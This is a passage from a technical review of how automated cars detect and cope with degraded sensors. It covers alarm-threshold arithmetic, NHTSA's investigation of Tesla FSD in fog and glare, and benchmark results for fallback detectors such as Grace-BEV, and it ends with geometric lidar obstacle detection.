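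The researchers trained DeepPOSE on 560 simulated trips averaging about 40 seconds and tested the comparison on another 140. The network's accuracy was nearly 99% on its training data but only about 72% on validation data, a sign that it had partly memorised the examples. Its position error was about as large as the GPS error that rain caused, or larger. A comparison of this kind cannot reliably detect an error smaller than the error in its reference, so the distance between the two paths could not show when the degradation began.

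Detection worked better when the GPS position wandered randomly around the true one, because the car's apparent direction then fluctuated sharply. The software detected this drift in 16 of 20 trips when it required the fluctuation to last through a five-second window. Shortening the window to three seconds left the detection rate at 80% but caused more false alarms. With only 20 trips, the true rate could plausibly be from about 56% to 94%. A car at 50 km/h travels almost 70 metres in five seconds. That delay may be acceptable for a slow drift in position but is far too long for a blocked front sensor.

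### Choosing the alarm threshold

Apart from simple checks such as the checksum, most of these methods produce a number, and designers choose the threshold that triggers an alarm. A more sensitive threshold detects more failures but also raises more false alarms. The balance between the two depends heavily on how rare failures are.

Suppose a fleet drives a million minutes and a sensor is degraded in one minute in every 1,000, giving 1,000 degraded minutes and 999,000 good ones. A monitor that detects 99% of the degraded minutes raises 990 correct alarms. If it also raises an alarm in 0.1% of the good minutes, it adds 999 false ones. About half of its alarms are therefore false, although both error rates look very low.

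The table compares this setting with two others, using invented error rates.

| Setting | Detection rate | False alarms in good minutes | Degraded minutes missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 99.9% | 1% | 1 | 9,990 | 91% |
| Middle | 99% | 0.1% | 10 | 999 | 50% |
| Strict | 90% | 0.01% | 100 | 100 | 10% |

For a single car, the middle setting means a false alarm about every 17 hours of driving. Passengers might tolerate that rate if each alarm only slows the car a little, but stopping in a live lane each time would create a hazard. Designers can therefore use a sensitive threshold for slowing down and a strict one for stopping.

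The same monitor's alarms are much more reliable in a foggy region. If one minute in 20 is degraded, the middle setting produces 49,500 correct alarms and 950 false ones, so only about 2% are false. Results from a test set with many foggy images can therefore be misleading. A monitor that classified 70% of both good and degraded minutes correctly, roughly Safe-D's score, would raise about 300,000 false alarms in the original million minutes and only 700 correct ones.

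Counting by the minute also hides delays. An alarm in the last second of a degraded minute counts as a detection, even if the car has already hit something.

### NHTSA's investigation of Tesla

NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's camera-only Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, centers on how well the system monitors camera health and how soon it warns the driver. When Tesla began moving away from radar in mid-2021, it introduced a "degradation detection system" to detect poor visibility and alert the driver. The alleged defect in this system has not been proven, and in every crash under investigation the fallback was a human driver.

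NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024, after reports of four crashes. In one, a 2021 Tesla Model Y with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian, according to CarComplaints.com's *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. The agency sent its first questions on 5 November in *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024).

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. By then the agency had identified nine crashes, with one death and one injury. It closed the first phase with *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) and opened the next with a second summary of the same title.

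In the crashes that NHTSA had reviewed, Tesla's FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed other crashes in similar surroundings. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, and warned the driver too late or not at all. The object detector and the monitor that checks for impaired cameras both depend on those cameras, so the same glare or dust could have caused both failures.

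Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash from the previous November. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. This does not establish that the update would have prevented those three, and it implies that the update would not have changed the other six. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

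The nine crashes do not give a failure rate, because NHTSA has not published how far these cars drove in fog, dust or glare. The agency also believes the count may be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that gaps in its own data and labelling prevented a uniform search for crashes with FSD engaged. NHTSA planned to examine six more recent incidents.

NHTSA's information request of 2 July 2026 names two versions of the monitor, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". For each, Tesla must provide the classification threshold and the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. These counts would give the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. To calculate what share of alarms on the road are false, NHTSA would also need to know how often the cars encounter poor visibility.

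The agency also asks for the number of training and test examples that contain fog, glare or airborne dust, and for ten randomly chosen examples of each condition that triggers the failsafe. A network could score well overall and still perform badly in dust if its test set contained very little dust.

NHTSA also asks how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view after it first appears, then to alert the driver, and then to disengage. It asks which conditions the system cannot recognise at all. A correct classification helps only if the driver notices the alert in time, so the agency also requests any tests of whether drivers still recognised that they needed to intervene after Tesla made the "FSD Degraded" alert yellow and silent in 2024.

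NHTSA also requests all material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), an openly critical article, argues that the document almost certainly contains evidence that radar detects things cameras miss. That may be right, but the document is not public, and its title alone does not show what Tesla's engineers found.

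Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has defended removing radar. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes a post in which he wrote that vision had become so good that radar reduced the signal-to-noise ratio. He told Electrek's editor that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but that no such radar existed at the time. The editor replied that such radars did exist.

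The argument about noise is plausible for an ordinary radar, whose ghost objects can cause needless braking. But removing the radar also removed a source of obstacle data that fog and glare barely affect, so the car depends more on a monitor that detects when its cameras are impaired.

Tesla also claims that "direct photon-counting", a capability it announced in April 2025, eliminates the degradation that glare causes. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the tests behind this claim and for its assessment of whether the feature would have helped in each crash. Tesla states on its website that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous.

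Tesla also cites its overall safety record of 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between major collisions with FSD engaged, compared with about 2.1 million for Teslas driven manually with active safety features (Teslarati, *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15*, 2026). These figures combine all driving conditions, so they do not show how well the system detects fog or glare.

Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to answer the July request. On 6 August, NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for the question about reducing false detections, because Tesla needed more time to compile the supporting studies. As of early October 2026, no public version of Tesla's answers had appeared, and no later step in the investigation was known. An engineering analysis typically takes up to 18 months, according to Electrek, and usually ends with NHTSA closing the case or seeking a recall.

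The counts may never become public. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of the company's first response confidential permanently, arguing that disclosure would help competitors. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that a later reply has no public version. Outside assessors may therefore have to judge the monitor without knowing its error rates.

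On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, so nobody inside can take over after an alert. NHTSA has opened a separate inquiry into how Tesla certified the car (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026), but it does not concern whether the car can detect poor visibility.

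## Learned detectors that keep working when a sensor is missing

After the monitor detects that the lidar has failed, the car has to find obstacles with its remaining sensors. Many learned detectors do this badly. A network trained on cameras and lidar together may detect almost nothing without the lidar, even if every camera still works.

Researchers usually study sensor loss by deleting one sensor's data from the *nuScenes* recordings and scoring the detector again. Most of the detectors they test use cameras and lidar but not radar, so the scores don't account for the data that radar would still provide on cars that have it.

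### Merging camera and lidar data in one grid

A lidar point has a position in space, but a camera pixel has only a direction. To combine them, many current detectors convert both to a bird's-eye view (BEV), a flat grid of the road seen from above with the car at its centre. For example, a grid of 200 × 200 cells covering a square 100 metres wide has cells half a metre across. For each cell, the detector stores a list of numbers, called features, that describe what the sensors recorded there.

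Lidar points go straight into this grid, but camera features first need an estimated distance. A common method, Lift-Splat-Shoot, estimates how likely each distance is for each part of the image. If a patch of a pedestrian's coat has a 70% chance of being 20 metres away and a 30% chance of being 21, the method adds the patch's features to both cells, weighted by 0.7 in the nearer cell and 0.3 in the farther one.

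Two research groups gave the name BEVFusion to similar detectors. Both detectors join the lidar list and the camera list end to end in each cell. Later layers combine neighbouring cells, and the detection head, the last part of the network, produces the boxes.

### Why the merged detector collapses

Suppose one unit in such a network reports a pedestrian when 0.9 × the lidar evidence plus 0.1 × the camera evidence exceeds 0.5. If both sensors detect the pedestrian clearly, each kind of evidence is 1 and the total is 1.0. If the lidar fails, its evidence becomes 0 and the total drops to 0.1, so the unit no longer reports the pedestrian. The camera evidence is unchanged, but the network learned to give it little weight because the more precise lidar was always present in training.

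Ge, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *MetaBEV*, measured how much accuracy BEVFusion loses when a sensor is missing. A camera-only version scored 35.6 mAP. The version trained on both cameras and lidar scored 68.5, but only 0.5 when they replaced its lidar features with zeros. Removing the cameras instead reduced the score only to 61.8.

The imbalance comes partly from training. In *UniBEV*, Wang, Caesar and colleagues (2023) trained a detector on samples of which half had both sensors and half had only one. When all the single-sensor samples were lidar-only, the detector scored 3.0 mAP on cameras alone. When they were all camera-only, it still scored 45.5 mAP on lidar alone. The network learns to use lidar well from any samples that include it, but it must train on some samples without lidar to learn to rely on cameras.

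Missing points can also mislead the network. In normal recordings, a cell without lidar points usually contains no object, so the network may learn to treat the absence of points as evidence of free space. After a lidar failure, no cell has any points. Some detectors also use lidar distances to place camera features in the grid, so the failure corrupts their camera data too.

A sensor that sends bad data instead of none can do similar damage. *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) reports drops of 5 to 16 points in a related task, assigning each lidar point to an object or surface. It also notes that a network that merges sensor data can do worse than one using a single sensor with good data.

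Detectors that merge camera and radar data usually rely mostly on the camera. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, found that disturbing the images did far more harm than disturbing the radar points. A car that falls back on cameras and radar may therefore depend mainly on its cameras.

### The nuScenes-R and nuScenes-C test sets

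Two public test sets, both made by altering the original nuScenes recordings, let researchers compare detectors on the same failures. nuScenes-R simulates broken sensors, and nuScenes-C contains 27 kinds of corruption, including weather, motion and misalignment.

*Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes the main nuScenes-R tests. One removes every lidar point, and another keeps only the points in the 120° in front of the car. A third deletes the lidar points on objects with a probability of 50%. For the cameras, one test blacks out all six images and another covers them with patches of simulated mud. Researchers often add a test that keeps only 4 of the lidar's 32 beams.

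Because the scenes stay the same, any change in the score comes from the simulated failure. But deleting data is a simple kind of failure. The tests do not include a frozen scan with a fresh timestamp, which is one of the most dangerous failures in the failure table.

### Grace-BEV step by step

*Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) presents Grace-BEV, an addition to existing BEV detectors. It gives the network a way to use the cameras without depending on lidar, then trains the network to rely on this method when the lidar data deteriorates.

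The detector first builds two sets of camera features. Pathway A uses lidar measurements to help place the image features in the grid, which makes them more accurate while the lidar works. Pathway B estimates distances from the images alone.

A small network called the router then decides how to mix the two. For each lidar feature, it takes the average and the maximum over the whole grid, and from these statistics it calculates a mixing coefficient α between 0 and 1. The mixed camera features are

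α × (features from A) + (1 − α) × (features from B).

If α is 0.8 and a feature in a cell is 1.0 in pathway A and 0.5 in pathway B, the mixed value is 0.9. One α applies to the whole frame, so the router cannot give more weight to pathway A in front of the car and to pathway B behind it.

The network next concatenates the original lidar features and the mixed camera features, as BEVFusion does, but then multiplies each number in each cell by its own factor between 0 and 1. A second small network, the gate, calculates these factors from the cell and its surroundings. If mud has emptied one wedge of the lidar scan, the gate can reduce the lidar features in that wedge and leave the others almost unchanged. The scaled features then go to the detection head.

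Training has three phases. In the first, the researchers start from a trained camera-only detector and train pathway B without lidar for one pass through the data. In the second, they freeze the parts that process the sensor data and train only the router and the gate for three passes. Half the samples contain data from both sensors, 25% have no lidar points, and 25% have blank images. Randomly removing a sensor this way is called modality dropout. In the third phase, they train the whole network for three more passes with the same proportions, at a learning rate 100 times lower.

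The order of training strongly affects accuracy when the lidar is lost. The full procedure gave 32.8 mAP, while training everything at once gave 4.8 on the same detector. Leaving out the first phase gave 2.1, and leaving out the second gave 21.4.

The proportion of training samples with a sensor removed also matters. The score after a complete lidar loss was 5.2 when every training sample included lidar, 22.1 when 10% lacked it, and 32.8 when 25% lacked it. Removing lidar from half the samples while never removing the cameras brought no further gain, and it reduced the score after a camera loss from 63.6 to 34.8.

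### How well Grace-BEV works

Zhang and colleagues added Grace-BEV to the two BEVFusion detectors, which they label MIT and AD, and to GraphBEV, a later, related detector. Each pair of figures in the table gives the mAP without and with Grace-BEV.

| Test | BEVFusion-MIT | BEVFusion-AD | GraphBEV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sensors working | 66.9 → 68.3 | 68.1 → 69.2 | 68.9 → 69.3 |
| Lidar lost | 0.0 → 32.8 | 0.0 → 34.7 | 0.0 → 34.2 |
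| Lidar covers only the front 120° | 20.2 → 41.1 | 21.1 → 42.1 | 20.9 → 42.8 |
| Only 4 lidar beams | 41.2 → 46.9 | 43.4 → 49.0 | 46.1 → 49.2 |
| Half the objects' lidar points deleted | 34.3 → 59.9 | 35.2 → 60.9 | 40.6 → 55.2 |
| All cameras lost | 56.2 → 63.6 | 57.3 → 65.7 | 59.2 → 64.2 |

The recovery after a complete lidar loss is large and consistent across the three detectors. The fallback also doesn't seem to make detection worse in normal driving, although the gains of 0.4 to 1.4 points with clean data are small enough that a second training run might change them.

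Some of the other gains depend on weak baselines. When Park and colleagues ran the unmodified BEVFusion-MIT with objects' lidar points deleted, it scored 63.2, higher than the 59.9 that Zhang and colleagues report with Grace-BEV. With four lidar beams, it scored 46.4, almost the same as Grace-BEV's 46.9. The two groups' baselines agree much better on complete lidar loss, the 120° view and camera loss, so the evidence for Grace-BEV is strongest in those cases.

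Grace-BEV raised the scores of all three detectors by 1.0 to 7.0 points at each of five levels of simulated fog, snow, rain, glare and darkness. BEVFusion-MIT's score rose from 50.0 to 55.4 in the heaviest fog and from 37.4 to 44.0 in the heaviest rain. In the heaviest snow it rose from 0.5 to 2.5, so the detector was practically useless either way. In the second-heaviest snow, BEVFusion-MIT scored 7.0 without Grace-BEV and 12.1 with it, while CenterPoint, which uses only lidar, scored 11.9, so Grace-BEV did little more than undo the harm from merging in the camera data.

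Simulated darkness is also a poor guide to a lidar failure at night, because the lidar still works in that test. Park and colleagues list more worrying results from real recordings. BEVFormer, a camera-only detector, scored 44.0 in rain but 21.2 at night. CenterPoint, which uses lidar, also dropped, from 59.2 to 35.4. Darkness does not affect lidar, so the night scenes must be harder for other reasons too, but BEVFormer still lost a larger share of its score. If a car loses its lidar at night, its fallback detector would probably score well below 34.7.

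A second failure is also serious when a vehicle has only cameras left. *Distortion-Aware PETR for BEV Object Detection with Mixed Pinhole-Fisheye Cameras* (2026) tested two camera-only detectors, PETR and a modified version of it, on a vehicle with ordinary cameras in front and very wide-angle ones at the sides. PETR scored 26.4 with the front-left camera lost and 3.9 with both front cameras lost. The modified version scored 28.6 and 17.5.

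### What the mixing coefficient does not measure

Zhang and colleagues warn against using α to monitor the lidar's health, even though α falls as the lidar data get worse. They describe it as a coefficient that training adjusts to improve detection, not a calibrated estimate of the lidar's reliability. They add that α does not cap the lidar's influence, because the original lidar features reach the gate without passing through the router.

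Their measurements support the warning. The average α was 0.81 with clean data and about 0.49 with no lidar, when a reliability estimate would be close to 0. The values for mildly and severely damaged scans also overlapped, so no threshold on α would separate them cleanly.

With the lidar missing, setting α to 0.5 by hand reduced the score from 32.8 to 24.1. This should have made almost no difference, because the router receives the same empty input in every frame and α should therefore stay near 0.49. The figures are hard to reconcile unless the two experiments removed the lidar in different ways, and an assessor should ask about them before relying on the router.

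The router's statistics would probably also fail to reveal a frozen scan, because it contains as many points as a fresh one and produces similar features. In that case, α would stay high while every moving object was in the wrong place. Grace-BEV outscored its baseline when the researchers delayed one sensor by up to three frames, but that is a much milder fault than a scan that never changes. The system therefore still needs the timestamp and repetition checks.

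### Other designs and their scores

Most of the alternatives also use modality dropout. They differ mainly in how they merge features and in whether they need other software to identify the missing sensor.

MetaBEV fills its grid using attention, a method that learns where each cell should take features from and how much weight to give them. Each sensor has its own small layers for this, so the network can skip a missing sensor instead of filling its place with zeros. This ability helped little until the network was trained with sensors missing. With ordinary training, MetaBEV scored only 2.9 after a lidar loss. When Ge and colleagues trained it on equal shares of camera-only, lidar-only and combined samples, it scored 39.0, and its score with both sensors rose slightly.

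UniBEV processes camera and lidar data with the same kind of network so that the two sets of features resemble each other. It then takes a weighted average of them, and if only the cameras are present, their weight becomes 1. Wang and colleagues argue that averaging is better than joining the features end to end because it avoids filling half of them with zeros when a sensor is missing. In their own test with the lidar missing, however, the weighted average scored only slightly higher, at 35.0 compared with 34.4. The similar processing of the two sensors probably matters more.

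MoME, by Park and colleagues, starts with a fixed set of candidate objects, each with a rough position. A router uses the features near each candidate to assign it to one of three decoders, which predict boxes from camera features, lidar features or both. With the lidar lost, 92% of candidates went to the camera decoder. When lidar covered only the front 120°, 62% went to the camera decoder and the rest went to the combined decoder. Grace-BEV's single α cannot make this kind of local choice. In simulated fog, though, 99% of MoME's candidates went to the combined decoder, so a router trained on complete losses barely changed its assignments when the input was degraded.

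Zhang and colleagues ran several of these designs under the same conditions. CMT is the attention-based detector that MoME builds on, and MEFormer is another detector with several decoders.

| Detector | All sensors | Lidar lost | Lidar in front 120° only | Cameras lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-MIT, modality dropout only | 56.1 | 12.1 | 11.8 | 44.1 |
| UniBEV | 63.2 | 33.5 | 38.9 | 57.1 |
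| BEVFusion-AD with Grace-BEV | 69.2 | 34.7 | 42.1 | 65.7 |
| CMT | 69.7 | 37.8 | 41.7 | 61.0 |
| MoME | 70.3 | 40.6 | 48.6 | 61.4 |
| MEFormer | 70.5 | 41.0 | 49.9 | 62.1 |

MoME and MEFormer score about six points higher than Grace-BEV when the lidar fails, but Grace-BEV does better when the cameras fail. Its main attraction is that it can be added to an existing detector with little overhead. On BEVFusion-MIT, it added 1.2 million parameters to the existing 40.8 million and increased the processing time from 40.76 to 40.81 milliseconds, measured on a data-centre graphics chip rather than a car's computer.

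The first row shows that modality dropout alone can be a poor tradeoff. It raised BEVFusion-MIT's score after a lidar loss from 0.0 to only 12.1 and lowered its score with all sensors working by more than ten points.

MetaBEV is missing from this comparison, but Wang and colleagues retrained it alongside UniBEV and a version of BEVFusion, all with the same dropout. On cameras alone, BEVFusion scored 22.6, MetaBEV 25.9 and UniBEV 35.0. MetaBEV's score is 13 points below its published figure. Its code was not public, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt it from the paper, and they trained all the detectors without the usual data augmentation. Because scores for the same design can differ this much between papers, ranking detectors by figures from separate papers makes little sense.

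Newer work often tries to repair an existing detector without rebuilding it. *ModalPatch* (2026) describes an add-on that predicts a missing sensor's features from earlier frames. It was tested with random losses in 10%, 30% and 50% of inputs. This suits brief interruptions, but after several seconds without lidar, the car has moved tens of metres and the earlier frames contain little about what is now ahead. *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* (Dong, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) describes an add-on with 3.3 million parameters that corrects the features after they are merged. It brought gains of 1.2% when cameras dropped out and 4.4% in low light.

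*Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) argues that methods designed for the loss of a whole sensor are less suited to partial damage, such as a water drop on a lens or a blocked wedge of a lidar scan. Grace-BEV's local gate partly addresses this problem. When Zhang and colleagues emptied regions of the scan around objects, Grace-BEV's advantage over BEVFusion-MIT grew from 3.9 points at the mildest of three levels to 8.9 at the most severe.

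### One adaptive network or two separate detectors

Grace-BEV and MoME adjust to the data they receive. The alternative is to keep a separate camera-only detector and switch to it when the sensor-health monitor detects a lidar failure.

After a complete lidar loss, the separate camera-only detector performs almost as well as the adaptive network. The one that Zhang and colleagues trained in their first phase scored 32.6 by itself, compared with 32.8 for the finished BEVFusion-MIT with Grace-BEV. The adaptive network is much better when some lidar data remain. It scored 41.1 with only the front 120° and 46.9 with only four beams, while a camera-only detector would stay at 32.6 in both cases because it does not use lidar.

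An adaptive network also reacts in the same frame in which the data change. A separate detector has to wait for the monitor to detect the fault, which might take 150 milliseconds for missing scans but five seconds for mud, and the main detector keeps using the bad data until then.

The separate detector is much easier to verify, however. Data from a broken lidar cannot affect it, so an assessor can test it on camera recordings alone, without considering every way a lidar might fail. In Grace-BEV, lidar features always reach the gate, so good results on deleted points and simulated fog do not show how it will behave when a damaged lidar produces an untested pattern.

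A separate fallback also makes updates easier to check. If engineers retrain the main detector to recognise a new kind of vehicle, the fallback does not change. Retraining an adaptive network can change its behaviour both with and without lidar, so engineers have to repeat all the failure tests.

Two detectors need more memory than one, and they may share weaknesses if trained on the same recordings. They also need a clear rule for choosing between them. Park and colleagues ran their three decoders in parallel and kept the output with the highest confidence. With all sensors working, this scored 33.4, compared with 70.3 for a single combined decoder, because the decoders' confidence scores were not comparable. The decision to switch to a fallback detector should therefore be based on evidence about the sensors rather than on which detector is more confident.

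*SB-BEVFusion* (Essl, Moscati and colleagues, 2026) puts an explicit switch inside one network, using two flags that indicate whether camera and lidar data are available. The network averages the two sensors' features when both are available, and sends one sensor's features straight to the shared later layers when only that sensor is available. An assessor can inspect the flags and confirm that the missing sensor has no path to the output.

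This design scored 20.0 on cameras alone, compared with 1.1 for the BEVFusion it modifies and the 35 published for UniBEV. On lidar alone it scored 64.5, up from BEVFusion's 56.4. It helped much less when sensor data were corrupted rather than missing. Averaged over several faults, it kept 77% of its normal score on a measure that combines mAP with errors in position, size and speed, compared with 75% for BEVFusion. Flags of this sort also depend on a monitor to set them correctly.

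A reasonable compromise is to let an adaptive network handle partial damage and to switch to a separate camera-only detector once the monitor confirms that the lidar has failed completely. The adaptive network is then used where it helps most, and the assessor can verify the handling of complete lidar loss separately. This leaves open how quickly the car should switch and when it should switch back.

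### Making the fallback cautious

Part of the drop from 69.2 to 34.7 mAP comes from objects that the detector found but misplaced, so that they fail the benchmark's tighter distance limits. The rest comes from missed objects, false alarms and wrong classes. The drop therefore does not mean that the car misses half of all pedestrians.

Two fallbacks with similar scores can also fail in opposite ways. BEVFusion without lidar and MetaBEV scored about three points apart, but in Wang and colleagues' example scenes, BEVFusion missed several objects while MetaBEV tended to report objects that were not there.

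*MambaFusion* (2026) describes a detector that kept 67.3% of its mAP after a complete lidar loss and claims that this preserves essential safety margins. The figure does not support that claim, because a safety margin depends on which objects the detector misses, how far away they are and how fast the car is going.

Modality dropout trains a detector to make the best guess it can from the cameras when the lidar is missing. It does not train the detector to report doubtful objects more readily, because removing the lidar from a training sample changes neither the correct answers nor the penalty for a miss relative to a false alarm.

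Engineers can add caution afterwards by lowering the confidence threshold. In principle, the right threshold depends on the relative harm of the two errors. If p is the probability that the box is real, M the harm from a miss and F the harm from a false alarm, the car should report the obstacle when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, or equivalently when p is greater than F / (F + M). If a miss is 50 times as harmful as needless braking, the car should react to any box whose probability of being real is above about 2%.

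A detector's confidence score is not such a probability, though, and its meaning can change when a sensor fails. Suppose that 30% of boxes with a score of 0.3 are real while the lidar works. Without the lidar, 15% or 50% of boxes with that score might be real. Engineers have to measure the new rate on recordings with the lidar removed and set a separate threshold for the fallback, preferably for each class and distance. Without that measurement, they can't tell whether a threshold copied from normal driving would make the car more or less cautious.

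The following invented figures show the cost. The car drives 2 kilometres to a stopping place at 30 km/h, which takes four minutes.

| Threshold | Pedestrians found out of 100 | False obstacles in the car's path per hour | False obstacles expected in four minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| 0.3 | 90 | 4 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 40 | 2.7 |

Lowering the threshold to 0.3 finds ten more pedestrians and makes the car brake needlessly about once in every four such trips, which seems worthwhile. Lowering it to 0.1 finds only five more pedestrians and causes nearly three needless stops per trip. The car might then stop repeatedly in traffic and risk being hit from behind.

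The best threshold also depends on how long the car uses the fallback. At a threshold of 0.3, a taxi using the fallback for eight hours would brake for about 32 obstacles that did not exist. A car that is only driving to the nearest stopping place can accept a higher rate of false alarms than one that keeps driving all day.

Requiring a box to appear in several frames removes some false alarms but delays detection. At 20 frames a second, waiting for five frames takes a quarter of a second, during which a vehicle at 30 km/h travels about 2 metres. This check does not remove false alarms that persist, such as a life-size picture of a person on the side of a van.

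The other adjustment is to enlarge the boundary of each obstacle, so that the planner keeps the car further away from it. This compensates for position errors, which are mostly errors in distance when only cameras still work. If the estimated distance of a pedestrian 20 metres away is typically off by 10%, the software could move the near edge of the boundary 2 metres closer to the car, or 4 metres for a wider margin. The car would then brake slightly earlier, which is a minor drawback.

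Enlarging the boxes sideways is more likely to block the car's path. If the car is passing parked vehicles with 80 centimetres to spare and the software adds 2 metres to every side of their boxes, the vehicles appear to block the lane and the car stops. An image gives direction much more accurately than distance, so a sideways margin of 30 centimetres may be enough, and the car can still pass. The margins should therefore be larger along the line of sight than across it, and should grow with distance.

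Neither adjustment helps when the network produces no box for an object. The car can then detect the object only by other means, such as a geometric detector that uses the distances its remaining lidars or radars measure.

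## Obstacle detection by geometry instead of learning

A geometric detector applies fixed rules to measured distances instead of using a trained network. The rules test only whether something rises from the road, so the detector can find a person carrying a mattress without having been trained on similar examples. However, it usually doesn't identify the object's class. It can report an object 25 metres ahead, but not whether it is a pedestrian or a rubbish bin.

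Losing object classes can be acceptable in a fallback detector, because many serious errors concern whether there is an obstacle at all. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reviews four fatal crashes that involved automated control. In three of them, the software did not detect a truck, a trailer or the crash cushion in front of a barrier. In the fourth, it kept changing the class of a pedestrian and ignored them as a result, which a detector without classes cannot do.

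### Why a car can avoid obstacles without classifying them

Bansal and colleagues start from the reach-avoid problem, in which a car has to reach its destination without entering an obstacle on the way. Let x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on be the car's position at each time step, D the destination, and O all the space that any obstacle occupies. The trip succeeds if κ = 1, where

κ = Σⱼ [ 1(x₀ ∉ O) × 1(x₁ ∉ O) × … × 1(xⱼ₋₁ ∉ O) × 1(xⱼ ∈ D) ].

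Each 1(…) equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over every step j up to a time limit, and the trip ends on arrival. If the car arrives at step 3 without touching anything, the term for j = 3 is 1 and the others are 0. If the car is inside an obstacle at step 2, the term for j = 3 is also 0 and the trip fails.

The usual version of the formula has a separate factor for each obstacle. A single factor for the space they occupy together gives the same result, because a car that is outside every obstacle is also outside that combined space. The planner therefore only needs to know which space is occupied, not what occupies it or where one obstacle ends and the next begins.

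For parked cars and other stationary obstacles, location is enough to determine whether the car would hit them. A moving obstacle's position changes, and its class helps predict where it will go. Bansal and colleagues assume the worst case instead of relying on class. They calculate everywhere the obstacle could reach before the car stops, given the obstacle's speed and maximum acceleration, and treat it as a collision risk if that region overlaps the car's path.

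Without object classes, the car has to be more cautious. Suppose it needs two seconds to stop and an unidentified object is 5 metres from its lane. If the object's top speed is assumed to be 2 m/s, it can move 4 metres in that time and can't reach the lane. If the car has to allow for 10 m/s, the object can move 20 metres, and the car would brake for almost everyone on the pavement.

An object's class also matters when the car cannot avoid every collision. In an example from Bansal and colleagues, a deer jumps into the road, and hitting it may be better than hitting another vehicle. A detector that reports only occupied space does not provide the class information needed to make that choice.

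For braking, the detector has to report the distance to the nearest point of each obstacle and the line on the road that the car must not cross. Only overestimates of the distance need a strict limit, because they can cause a crash, while underestimates cause needless braking. An obstacle's height matters only for deciding whether the car fits underneath. The detector can leave out a vehicle completely hidden behind a wall, because a car that avoids the wall avoids the vehicle too.

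### From lidar returns to obstacles

Bansal and colleagues chose Depth Clustering, a published lidar method that removes the road from the scan and then groups the remaining returns into objects. Bogoslavskyi and Stachniss, in *Efficient Online Segmentation for Sparse 3D Laser Scans*, arrange the returns in a range image, which has one row for each beam, one column for each horizontal direction, and a distance in each pixel.

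To find the road, the software works up each column and calculates the slope of the line between successive returns. If two beams point ξ₁ and ξ₂ below the horizontal and measure distances R₁ and R₂, the slope is

α = atan2( |R₁ sin ξ₁ − R₂ sin ξ₂|, |R₁ cos ξ₁ − R₂ cos ξ₂| ),

which is the angle whose tangent is the height difference divided by the horizontal difference. On a flat road, α is 0°, and on a vertical surface it is 90°. In the version that Bansal and colleagues analyse, the lowest return counts as road. If the slope then changes by more than 10° from one pair of returns to the next, the upper return belongs to an obstacle, and so does everything above it in the column.

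Suppose a lidar is 2.184 metres above the road, like the roof lidar in Waymo's public dataset, and has beams 0.3° apart. A box 30 centimetres tall stands 20 metres away. The beam pointing 6.4° below horizontal reaches the road at 2.184 / tan 6.4°, or 19.47 metres. The next beam would reach it at 20.44 metres but hits the box first.

| Beam below horizontal | Horizontal distance | Height | Slope from the return below | Change in slope | Label |
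|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7° | 18.59 m | 0 cm | 0° | 0° | Road |
| 6.4° | 19.47 m | 0 cm | 0° | 0° | Road |
| 6.1° | 20.00 m | 5 cm | 5° | 5° | Road |
| 5.8° | 20.00 m | 15 cm | 90° | 85° | Obstacle |
| 5.5° | 20.00 m | 26 cm | 90° | 0° | Obstacle |

The software labels the lowest return on the box as road, because a rise of 5 centimetres over the 53 centimetres since the last road return is a slope of 5°. It finds the box with the next beam. A box 10 centimetres tall would produce only the lowest return, so the software would miss it. If the same low box were 20 centimetres closer, the beam would hit it at a height of 7 centimetres, 33 centimetres beyond the last road return. The slope would then be 12°, and the software would find the box.

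The original software by Bogoslavskyi and Stachniss differs in ways that matter to an assessor. It sets the road threshold at 5° and uses the 10° threshold for the grouping step. It also smooths the slopes in each column before comparing them, because some lidars produce many stray measurements. It then spreads the road label from the lowest row to any neighbouring pixel with a similar slope, including pixels to the side.

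The beam at 5.2° passes over the box and reaches the road behind it at 24 metres. The original version can label this return as road by spreading sideways from the next column, while the simplified version labels it as an obstacle. This error does no harm to braking, since the box is closer.

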